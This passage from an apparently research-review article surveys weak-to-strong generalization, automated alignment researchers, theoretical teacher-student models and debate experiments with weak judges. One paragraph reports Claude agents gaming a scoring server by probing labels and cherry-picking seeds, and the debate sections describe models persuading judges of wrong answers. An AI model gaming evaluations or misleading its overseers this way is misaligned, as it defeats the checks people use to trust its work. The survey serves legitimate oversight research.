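EleutherAI raised that possibility itself when it warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models. Its pair of models also may not belong in the region of OpenAI's chart where the confidence loss had little effect. The student was trained with 7 × 10²³ operations, almost a hundred times what a model of its size would take at 20 tokens per parameter. Placing the student by its training operations would move it two powers of ten up a scale that covers seven, towards the sizes where the confidence loss began to help. But the extra training did not make it as capable as a model built with that much compute at the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters, so it probably belongs somewhere between the two positions.

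The confidence loss worked less well in a later study. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text that differed from their training data, using one pair of Llama models and one pair of Qwen models. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss | Strong ceiling |
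|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |

With the confidence loss, PGR fell from about 11% to less than 1% in the Llama pair and from 30% to 18% in the Qwen pair. These drops look large because the ceilings are only about four points above the supervisors. Accuracy fell by about half a point in each pair. Training through intermediate sizes also made almost no difference.

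The two studies got opposite results, as one would expect of a method that does very little at these model sizes. Neither provides evidence about the widest capability gaps, where OpenAI found that the confidence loss worked.

### Gap and student size in the contrastive experiments

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* did vary model size. It is the source of the earlier claims that smaller gaps bring larger improvements and that larger students improve more.

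The supervisor in these experiments writes sample answers for the student to learn from. The researchers first tune the supervisor to write answers that score well, and keep a copy of the untuned version. They then choose each word of an answer by comparing the two versions, a technique called contrastive decoding:

score of a word = (1 − α) × log(tuned probability / untuned probability) + α × log(tuned probability)

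The first term raises the scores of words that tuning made more likely. With α at 1, that term disappears and the supervisor writes normally. Suppose tuning raised the probability of one word from 20% to 40% and lowered that of another from 50% to 45%. The supervisor would normally pick the second word. With α at 0.5, the first word scores about −0.11 and the second about −0.45, so the supervisor picks the first.

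The student learns to imitate these answers. In a second stage, it trains on pairs in which the supervisor's answer is treated as better than one of the student's own. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average win rate rose from 35.2% to 52.7%. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the student's answer to a reference model's. The paper has no strong ceiling, so it cannot report PGR.

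The paper supports its two claims with four pairs of sizes:

| Supervisor → student (billions of parameters) | Difference | Ratio | Role in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 7 | 5.5 | 4.7 | Larger gap |
| 7 → 7 | 0 | 1 | Smaller gap |
| 1.5 → 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Smaller student |
| 3 → 7 | 4 | 2.3 | Larger student |

Only the supervisor changes between the first two rows. The 7 → 7 pair has no weak supervisor in the usual sense, since the student learns from a tuned model of its own size.

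In the last two rows both models grow, and the gap between them also widens if measured as a difference in parameters. Measured as a ratio, which is how OpenAI's chart represents distance, the gap rises only from 2 to 2.3. By that measure, the comparison is close to enlarging both models while keeping the gap constant, so it supports a claim about the capability level at least as well as one about the student.

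The paper includes two pairs that allow a direct test of student size, 1.5 → 3 and 1.5 → 7, but does not compare them in its discussion.

Size also turns out to be a small part of what made a supervisor useful. The researchers trained the same 7-billion Qwen student on answers from the same 3-billion Qwen model, prepared in different ways:

| Source of the answers | Student's average win rate |
|---|---|
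| None (student before training) | 35.2 |
| Untuned supervisor | 23.4 |
| Untuned supervisor, with the confidence loss | 25.3 |
| Tuned supervisor | 35.9 |
| Tuned supervisor with contrastive decoding, first stage only | 48.0 |

The student's score varies by almost 25 points across the rows, although the parameter counts are identical. In the two rows with ordinary answers and plain training, the student scored close to its supervisor, which averaged about 23 untuned and about 38 tuned. Adding the confidence loss made little difference. OpenAI had designed it for questions with a few possible answers, whereas here the student was learning to write whole replies.

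The researchers also used a larger model to tune the supervisors. Each supervisor wrote five answers to every prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst. The 3-billion-parameter supervisors therefore passed on judgements from a model about as large as the students. People overseeing a superhuman system could not learn from such a model unless they already trusted it.

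The paper also swapped supervisors between families. The Qwen student averaged 52.7 with the Qwen supervisor and 51.7 with the Llama one. The Llama student averaged 41.6 with the Llama supervisor and 42.8 with the Qwen one. The paper concludes that crossing families lowers the average by 1 to 1.5 points, but that fits only the Qwen student. Supervisor strength is a simpler explanation that fits both, since each student did roughly a point better with the tuned Qwen supervisor, which had an average win rate of about 38 against about 30 for the Llama one. Even so, these differences may be noise, because the individual win rates have margins of error of up to three points.

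### Nine Claude agents and a pair of Qwen models

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents search for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both models come from Alibaba but belong to different generations, and only the supervisor had been trained as a chat assistant.

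The researchers chose this pair for practical reasons. The student was much stronger than the supervisor, the supervisor still did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. The short runs matter most for an automated search, since agents can try hundreds of ideas only if each one is quick to test.

The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. This is close to OpenAI's reward-modelling task, on which plain training had done poorly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 different, deliberately vague starting ideas. The agents wrote their own code, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

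Part of that rise may come from the way the agents got their scores. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, which let them tune against the test set. Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring version. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic reports that it detected cheating and disqualified those entries. Even without cheating, the best of many scores on the same test tends to be too high.

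A fairer check is to test a finished method on data the agents had not worked on. The researchers moved two methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding, where the task was to decide whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat replies | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A second method | not listed | 0.75 | worse than no improvement |

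Changing the data while keeping the same models halved one method's PGR and made the other method harmful. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the student's ability before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code than mathematics.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using the company's own training systems. The technical post identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the Qwen pair. The method that had reached 0.97 was a different one.

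EM Posterior uses the student's initial preferences to correct the supervisor's labels. Before any training, the student compares each pair of replies under several wordings of the question and in both orders. The probabilities it gives to A and B show which reply it prefers and how strongly. The method also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples, and combines the student's preferences with the supervisor's labels using Bayes' rule.

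Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on examples of that kind. If the student initially gives B a probability of 80%, the combined probability of B is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%

The corrected label therefore favours B. If the student has no preference and gives each reply 50%, the same formula gives B 30%, so the label stays with A at 70%, the supervisor's own reliability. After the student is trained on the corrected labels, its new predictions are used in a second round of corrections.

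On Sonnet 4, the best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the trial ran into the second case, because the model's initial preferences on Anthropic's own comparison data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw those preferences out, since they had only asked the model to answer A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities of whole replies might reveal stronger preferences, but they had tried neither.

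This explanation is plausible. The data may have been part of the problem too, because comparisons between two good replies would produce weak preferences in almost any model. The trial cannot separate these explanations because so much changed at once:

| | Agents' search | Sonnet 4 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Student's family | Qwen | Claude |
| Student's size | 4 billion parameters | Not published |
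| Supervisor | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Not named |
| Data | Public sets of rated chat replies | Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons |
| Training systems | Small runs of under two hours | Anthropic's production systems |
| Reported result | PGR | Points on a held-out evaluation |

The capability gap almost certainly changed as well, but the post gives neither a supervisor's score nor a strong ceiling for the Sonnet trial, so readers cannot convert the 0.5 points into PGR. The method would have closed a quarter of the distance if the ceiling had been two points above the starting score, but only a fortieth if it had been 20 points above.

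The technical post reports that a method with a PGR of 0.78 on one pair of small models made no measurable difference in one trial on a very different model. Other accounts describe the method differently. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method, and its headline adds that the results "vanished in production". A reader of these accounts would conclude that a PGR of 0.97 had fallen to nothing, although The Decoder's article does mention the small models, the simple scoring method and the researchers' explanation.

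The trial shows that a high PGR on a small pair does not guarantee a gain on a production model, which is a warning against treating 0.97 as a measure of progress on supervising stronger systems. It is weak evidence that methods from small models generally fail on large ones, because the researchers moved only one method, once. It also cannot show that size caused the failure. The coding results give reason to doubt that it did, since a method that relied on the student's initial abilities had already failed on coding without any change of model.

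If the method had worked on Sonnet 4, the result would have been easier to interpret, because researchers would not have needed to know which of the changes in model family, data and training systems mattered most. To learn from a failure, they would have to change fewer things at a time. They could first change only the student, by using a larger Qwen3 base model with the same supervisor and chat data, then change the data, and finally the model family.

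Wen and colleagues expect problems when moving methods in either direction. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed in their search because the small models were not capable enough. These approaches might work on larger models, but agents that search only on small ones would discard them. Such a search can also pick a method that fails at scale. In the other direction, a method that depends on a strong model's untrained abilities could fail on a small one.

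### Larger models in smaller steps

A successor study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, did not transfer its methods as far. Claude agents looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. Anthropic presented the work in August 2026 as building on the weak-to-strong experiment, but the students did not learn from a weaker model's labels. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the scores came from public benchmarks.

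For each of ten problems, the researchers then applied a leading method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The gains on a benchmark the agents had never seen held up on the larger models. The problem and the benchmark stayed the same, so this is a much better test of the effect of model size than the Sonnet trial, but it covers a small range. A factor of 4.7 in parameters is a factor of about 22 in training compute if training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, while OpenAI's grid covered seven orders of magnitude.

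Chen and colleagues also searched directly on a large model, so they didn't have to move a method from a smaller one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

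The agent was optimising the audit score, so 65% is the best of many attempts, measured on the same test used to select it. The capability gap was also tiny. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 worked as the researcher, and the audit was used to evaluate its results. The experiment tests whether a slightly weaker model can find good training data for a stronger one when it has a reliable score to aim for. People supervising a superhuman model might not have such a score.

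## Mathematical models that set teacher and student size separately

Larger language models have usually also learned more in pretraining, so if a larger student outperforms its supervisor, the reason could be either its size or its pretraining. Theorists avoid this problem by studying networks that have no pretraining. They can set the sizes of the student and supervisor independently and often calculate the error of each. Papers in this area usually call the supervisor a teacher.

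### Networks with a frozen random layer

A random-feature network has two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a fixed random mixture of the inputs. Training adjusts only the second layer, which sets how much each unit counts towards the answer. In a network that estimates house prices, for example, one unit might add 0.3 times the floor area to −1.2 times the age, and another might combine them in other random proportions. A network with 2,000 such mixtures can fit more price patterns than one with 20.

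A network's width is its number of units. Two networks that draw their mixtures in the same way have the same architecture and training method, so they differ only in width. A researcher can pair any supervisor width with any student width.

Medvedev and colleagues gave the supervisor an unlimited supply of correct answers, so its only remaining error came from having too few units. The student learned only from the supervisor's answers. The proofs treat the student as infinitely wide, so only the supervisor's width varies. Error is the average squared distance from the right answer, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

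### How far a wider student can get ahead

The proofs cover two kinds of network. In the first, each unit replaces negative values with zero, as many real networks do, and the student's error is at most about the supervisor's error to the power 1.49. The second kind omits this step, and its inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Its power is 2. Both results hold up to constants and slowly growing factors, and the 1.49 figure also relies on a widely tested but unproved approximation.

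If widening the supervisor cuts its error to a tenth, the bound on the student's error falls to about a thirtieth of its earlier value in the first setting and a hundredth in the second. Performance gap recovered (PGR) approaches 1 in both settings because the student's error becomes negligible next to the supervisor's, so PGR doesn't reflect the large difference between the two students. In simulations of the first setting, with supervisors of up to 256 units and a student of 16,384, the student's error scaled as the supervisor's error to the power 1.85. This is a faster fall than the bound guarantees, so the bound is probably too cautious.

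The gain comes from the order in which the student learns. In these settings, the right answer depends only on input directions that vary a lot. A narrow supervisor cannot separate these from the faint directions, so much of its error ends up in the faint ones. The student starts from zero and learns each direction at a speed set by its variance:

share learned = 1 − e^(−variance × training time)

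Suppose a strong direction has variance 1 and a faint one has variance 0.01. At training time 5, the student has learned 99% of what the supervisor's answers contain in the strong direction and 5% in the faint one, so it has picked up the useful part and little of the error. By time 500, it has learned over 99% in both directions and copies the supervisor's mistakes. Early stopping is essential in this model, whereas OpenAI's students usually beat their supervisors without it.

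Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. If the supervisor's error is s, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3s) − √(1 − s))² / 4

which is never less than three quarters of s². The last column of the table assumes a strong ceiling with no error.

| Supervisor's error | Student's error is at least | PGR at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
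| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

In this model, a supervisor that barely improves on always answering zero cannot produce an accurate student, however wide the student is. Training through a chain of students, as in OpenAI's chess experiment, might help a little. When the supervisor's error is 0.5, the proved lower bound on the student's error is 0.19 for a single student and 0.09 for a chain of any length, so a chain cannot remove the error entirely.

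### When the student has to be wider

Real supervisors learn from a limited number of imperfect labels, which gives them two kinds of error. Bias is the error that remains whichever sample of labels the model gets, for example because it has too few units. Variance is the error that changes from sample to sample, for example because the model has fitted noise.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies both bias and variance in a model where the supervisor and the student each have their own width, number of examples and ridge penalty. The penalty on large weights lowers variance and raises bias.

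The comparison uses scaling exponents, which describe how fast error falls as the supervisor gets more correct labels. With an exponent of 2/3, a thousand times as many labels cut the error by a factor of 100. The best exponent is 2αr / (1 + 2αr) for r up to 1. Here α measures how quickly the variance drops from one input direction to the next, and r measures how strongly the right answer concentrates in the high-variance directions. With α = 2 and r = 0.5, the best exponent is 2/3.

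If the supervisor has the best width and penalty, its student cannot have a better exponent, though the student's error could still be lower by a constant factor. If the supervisor's error is mostly variance, some choice of student size and penalty gives the student a better exponent.

The student in that case can be much smaller than its supervisor. With the same α and r, a million correct labels and almost no penalty, a supervisor with at least a million units fits so much noise that its error does not fall as labels are added. By the formulas of Wu and colleagues, a student with about 100 units can still reach the best exponent if the supervisor labels at least a million new examples for it, because the student is too small to reproduce the noise. The supervisor is called "weak" here because of its accuracy, regardless of its size.

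When the supervisor's error is mostly bias, a better exponent is possible only under narrower conditions, and the student must be wider than the supervisor. The supervisors in Medvedev and colleagues' study are closest to this case because they had unlimited labels but too few units.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that a student can also gain with no size advantage. The supervisor and student are both linear regressions on the same inputs, so they can represent exactly the same functions. Neither uses a penalty or early stopping. The student is limited only by the number of examples the supervisor labels for it.

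In one simulation with 400 inputs, the supervisor learned from 200 noisy labels. With fewer than about 17 examples, the student did worse than the supervisor because it lost too much of the useful signal. Between about 17 and 400 examples it did better, because it kept mostly the high-variance directions and dropped many of the others, where noise did more damage. At 400 examples it had enough information to copy the supervisor exactly. The student can do better only if some directions vary more than others, because otherwise it loses signal and noise in the same proportion.

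Size matters again when the two models have separate random features and the supervisor's labels contain no noise. The student then needs more features than the supervisor to outperform it, though that may not be enough. Suppose there are 400 input variables, of which 20 matter, and the supervisor has 16 features and the student 320. The formulas of Zeinalpour and Najafi predict that the student outperforms the supervisor with about 45 to 143 labelled examples, does worse with 143 to 650, and outperforms it again above 650. An experimenter who tested this pair with only 300 examples would conclude that a student 20 times as wide as its supervisor cannot outperform it.

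### Language models trained on another model's predictions

In distillation, a student model learns to match another model's probabilities for the next word, which makes it a close relative of weak-to-strong training. Developers normally use it to make small models out of large ones, but the supervisor can also be the smaller model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters in many combinations. All the models had the same basic design and were trained on the same English web text. The students started from scratch and learned only from the supervisor's predictions.

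The supervisor's size and training data affected the student only through the supervisor's own loss, measured as cross-entropy on the real next words. For supervisors in one family, a measurement of capability can therefore replace the parameter count. Better supervisors produced better students only up to a point. Beyond it, the supervisor's predictions became too hard for the student to match, and the student got worse.

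Students larger than their supervisors sometimes outperformed them, but only with limited training data. As the supervisor labelled more words, the student's loss rose again until it equalled the supervisor's. Busbridge and colleagues thus observed the complete copying expected with unlimited training data, which agrees with the regression models. A gain measured with one number of labels may therefore disappear with more.

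Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 supervisors. The student also learned from the real next words in the text. A supervisor with 0.7 billion parameters and less training than the student raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by a relative 1.3% over ordinary pretraining, or roughly half a percentage point. This comparison doesn't show whether the student beat its supervisor, and the gain depends on having correct answers to mix in.

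### Supervisors with the same accuracy

The same experiments can be used to check whether the supervisor's loss is all that matters. Three of the supervisors had nearly equal perplexity, a measure based on loss that is lower for better models. They also performed similarly on text from other sources and on the benchmarks. The last three columns give the student's improvement over ordinary pretraining.

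| Supervisor's parameters | Supervisor's training tokens | Supervisor's perplexity | Same kind of text | Other text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 50 billion | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8.0 billion | 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

On text like the training data, the three supervisors helped the student almost equally, as Busbridge and colleagues would predict. On other text, the supervisor the same size as the student helped noticeably more than the largest one. Some of the difference between supervisors may be noise, because Lu and Liu picked the best mixing weight for each measure separately.

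Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine its student's error. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it cannot represent, which it filters out. In their example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Such numbers would arise if the supervisor's error consisted of parts of size 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student then beats its supervisor if it inherits the small part and does worse if it inherits the large one. This fits OpenAI's finding that sets of equally accurate labels gave very different PGR.

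Without any correct answers, it is impossible to tell from the inputs and the supervisors' labels whether a student will do better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the inputs and all the supervisors' labels are identical, but a student trained on the first supervisor has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

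Some correct labels solve the problem by making it possible to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the number of supervisors and does not increase with student size. This is encouraging for tasks where people can check a few answers at great expense. The proofs cover only linear students with squared error, and all the experiments use artificial data.

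### Assumptions that fail for language models

The proofs show that a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. OpenAI's grid of experiments could not test this because all its language students had been pretrained. The proofs also show that the effect of student size can reverse depending on the type of supervisor error, the number of labels and when training stops. None of them predicts the size of the gain for a particular pair of language models, because several of their assumptions do not hold for such models.

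Medvedev and colleagues' limit applies to a student whose trainable layer starts at zero. Developers fine-tune language models from a pretrained starting point, and a student that is already good at the task can have a much lower error than the limit allows. Medvedev and colleagues compare this to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese names from a teacher who does not speak the language. The minimum errors in the table therefore don't limit what GPT-4 could learn from a weak supervisor.

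Fine-tuning also changes a language model's internal features, but the random-feature models keep features frozen. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student is a small image-style network that learns its own features from a simpler supervisor, which can only guess on the hardest examples. With plenty of data that combines easy and hard clues, the student gets almost everything right early in training, despite its supervisor's mistakes. Further training brings its error back close to the supervisor's. The two networks differ in architecture as well as size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

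The assumption in the random-feature proofs that matters most for human supervision is that the right answer depends on the patterns the student learns first, and that much of the supervisor's error is in patterns the student learns late. Nobody has shown that human mistakes fit this assumption. If they are as easy to imitate as Burns and colleagues feared, a student may learn them early, and stopping training early would then preserve them.

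## Debate before weaker judges: the experiments of 2022 to 2024

Experiments on debate usually measure how well the supervisor does, while weak-to-strong experiments measure how well the student does. In debate experiments, a judge who could not answer a question alone reads arguments from a model that knows more, and the score is how often the judge then picks the right answer. The arguing models correspond to the student because the judge oversees them, but most of the experiments do not train them.

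Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and each tries to convince a human judge. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, models trained to win debates should learn to argue for the truth.

### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

Most of the experiments use questions with two possible answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

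In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and both answers and picks one without help. The score shows how much the judge already knew.

In consultancy, the judge talks to a single model, the consultant. The researchers assign it one of the two answers to argue for, whether or not that answer is correct. The judge can usually ask questions between turns, and chooses an answer at the end. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this protocol as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one reward whatever convinces them. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge starts from even odds, as in a debate.

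In debate, two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers. In each round, both usually write at the same time and can see only the earlier rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds and limited transcripts in both protocols to 900 words. Its AI judges favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, so unequal lengths would have distorted the comparison.

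*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example of a debate about a family travelling through space in a science-fiction story. One debater argued that they were missionaries and quoted a character who planned to build a community. The other argued that they wanted to make money and quoted the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misreading its quotation. The judge had not read the story and had to decide from the quotations and arguments alone.

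### A judge without the text and a judge without the skill

The judge in that debate was weak only because it had not seen the story. It was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, and was much more capable in general than the debaters, which were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both their main judge and their strongest debater. They note that the strong and weak sides in their experiment differ only in access to information.

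A judge can also be weak because it cannot follow the reasoning. Suppose two bookkeepers disagree about an entry in a bakery's accounts. If the owner just hasn't seen the receipts, one bookkeeper can settle the dispute by producing the right one. But an owner who doesn't understand depreciation might side with the wrong bookkeeper even after seeing every receipt.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and ability between debaters and judge, using nine tasks. In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. In five "closed" tasks, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and one task with images, everyone saw the same material, so any gap between debaters and judge had to come from ability.

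They also read 24 debates from closed tasks in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve came from a logic test, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this.

Hidden-text experiments therefore test whether a judge can use evidence that someone else has selected, and they depend on the judge being able to trust that evidence. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story. Judges were less accurate without quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, so the arguments, on balance, helped the dishonest side. A superhuman model's evidence may be much harder to verify than a sentence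 in a story.

### People as supervisors

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment now called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The weaker group tries to get good answers out of the model, and the stronger group shows what a good answer is. For example, people without medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors could check the advice.

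Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants who answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it. The experiment varied the help supervisors received but not the model. It gives no evidence about models better than every expert, because sandwiching needs a stronger group or an answer key to check against.

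In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made the judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues used the same dataset but let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. They also tested GPT-4 as debater and consultant. All the judges were people who had not read the stories.

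| Who argues | Judge's accuracy, debate | Judge's accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, the 10-point advantage of debate was statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

Michael and colleagues interpret the table as showing that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as the debaters become more skilled, from GPT-4 to trained people. Both changes were in that direction, but neither was statistically significant. GPT-4 and people also differ in more than skill, so the comparison is closer to a change of model family than to a stronger student. GPT-4, for instance, was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants with the wrong answer misled the judge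 40% of the time. The team also added consultancy and GPT-4 only partway through collecting the data.

Later results contradicted the finding that AI debaters gave no benefit. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a program kept the most persuasive. They tested AI judges and 21 trained human judges, who were paid annotators.

| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
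| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| With the full story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

With the AI judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering alone and reading the story, calculated with the same kind of formula as PGR. Debate also beat consultancy when the judges were human. Letting people question the debaters made no difference.

Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the AI judge and by 10 with human judges, mainly because people were much better at resisting a consultant. A study with only AI judges would have overestimated how much human supervisors gain from debate. This matters because most later debate research uses AI judges in place of people.

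Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, later tested human judges without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological subjects before non-experts. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports the 2023 and 2024 findings in a harder setting, but the 16-point rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the debate group started below chance and even random guessing after the debate would have raised its score to about 50%.

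Among AI judges in the same study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

### Stronger debaters before a fixed judge

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them. In some cases, a debater wrote several versions of an argument, and another model picked the one it rated most convincing. In others, the debater revised its argument in response to criticism. The researchers applied these methods to four language models to create 20 debaters of varying skill, which competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

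The researchers turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one debater beats the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates, and a lead of 200 means winning about 76%.

Each debater also got separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong answer. When two copies of the same model debate, the difference between these ratings predicts the judge's accuracy, because the judge is correct whenever the copy arguing for the right answer wins. A judge accuracy of 76% therefore corresponds to a rating about 200 points higher for arguing the right answer than for arguing the wrong one.

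The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, and the judge was more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

The debater's underlying model affected its persuasiveness more than any other factor, so the trend is partly a comparison across model families, from Mixtral and GPT-3.5 through Claude 2.1 to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising once it had 16 versions of an argument to choose from. Arnesen and colleagues later described the relationship between skill and accuracy as ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level, which are the closest in the range to future models.

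Their own experiment avoids the change of family. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the training favoured the one that made the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

Over this training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions (p < 10⁻⁶), although the judge had never trained on these debates and the debater had never trained to make the judge accurate. The number of parameters stayed the same, so this experiment isolates debating skill better than Khan's tournament does. The debater also learned to quote almost twice as much from the story, which would help a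 judge without the text.

Kenton and colleagues concluded that stronger debaters help, but less than the work on QuALITY had suggested. They compared Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 in one-round debates, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. On extractive tasks, the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied little. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

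In the main versions of these three experiments, the experimenters strengthened the debaters but never beyond the judge's level, so the debaters' only advantage was having read the text. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues repeated their comparisons with weaker judges and got broadly similar results, which is better evidence for oversight. The strongest debaters in those comparisons were still only GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5.

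### Weaker judges before fixed debaters

The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues held the debaters fixed and changed the judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in every debate, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each task had 128 questions. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Task type | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
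|---|---|
| Extractive (judge cannot see the article) | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B, which gained nothing |
| Closed (everyone sees the same material) | Worse for Gemma 7B; better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1); worse for Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Images | No significant difference (p = 0.11); Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge |

On extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. The image task had no weaker judge because only one of the four models, Gemini Pro 1.5, could process images.

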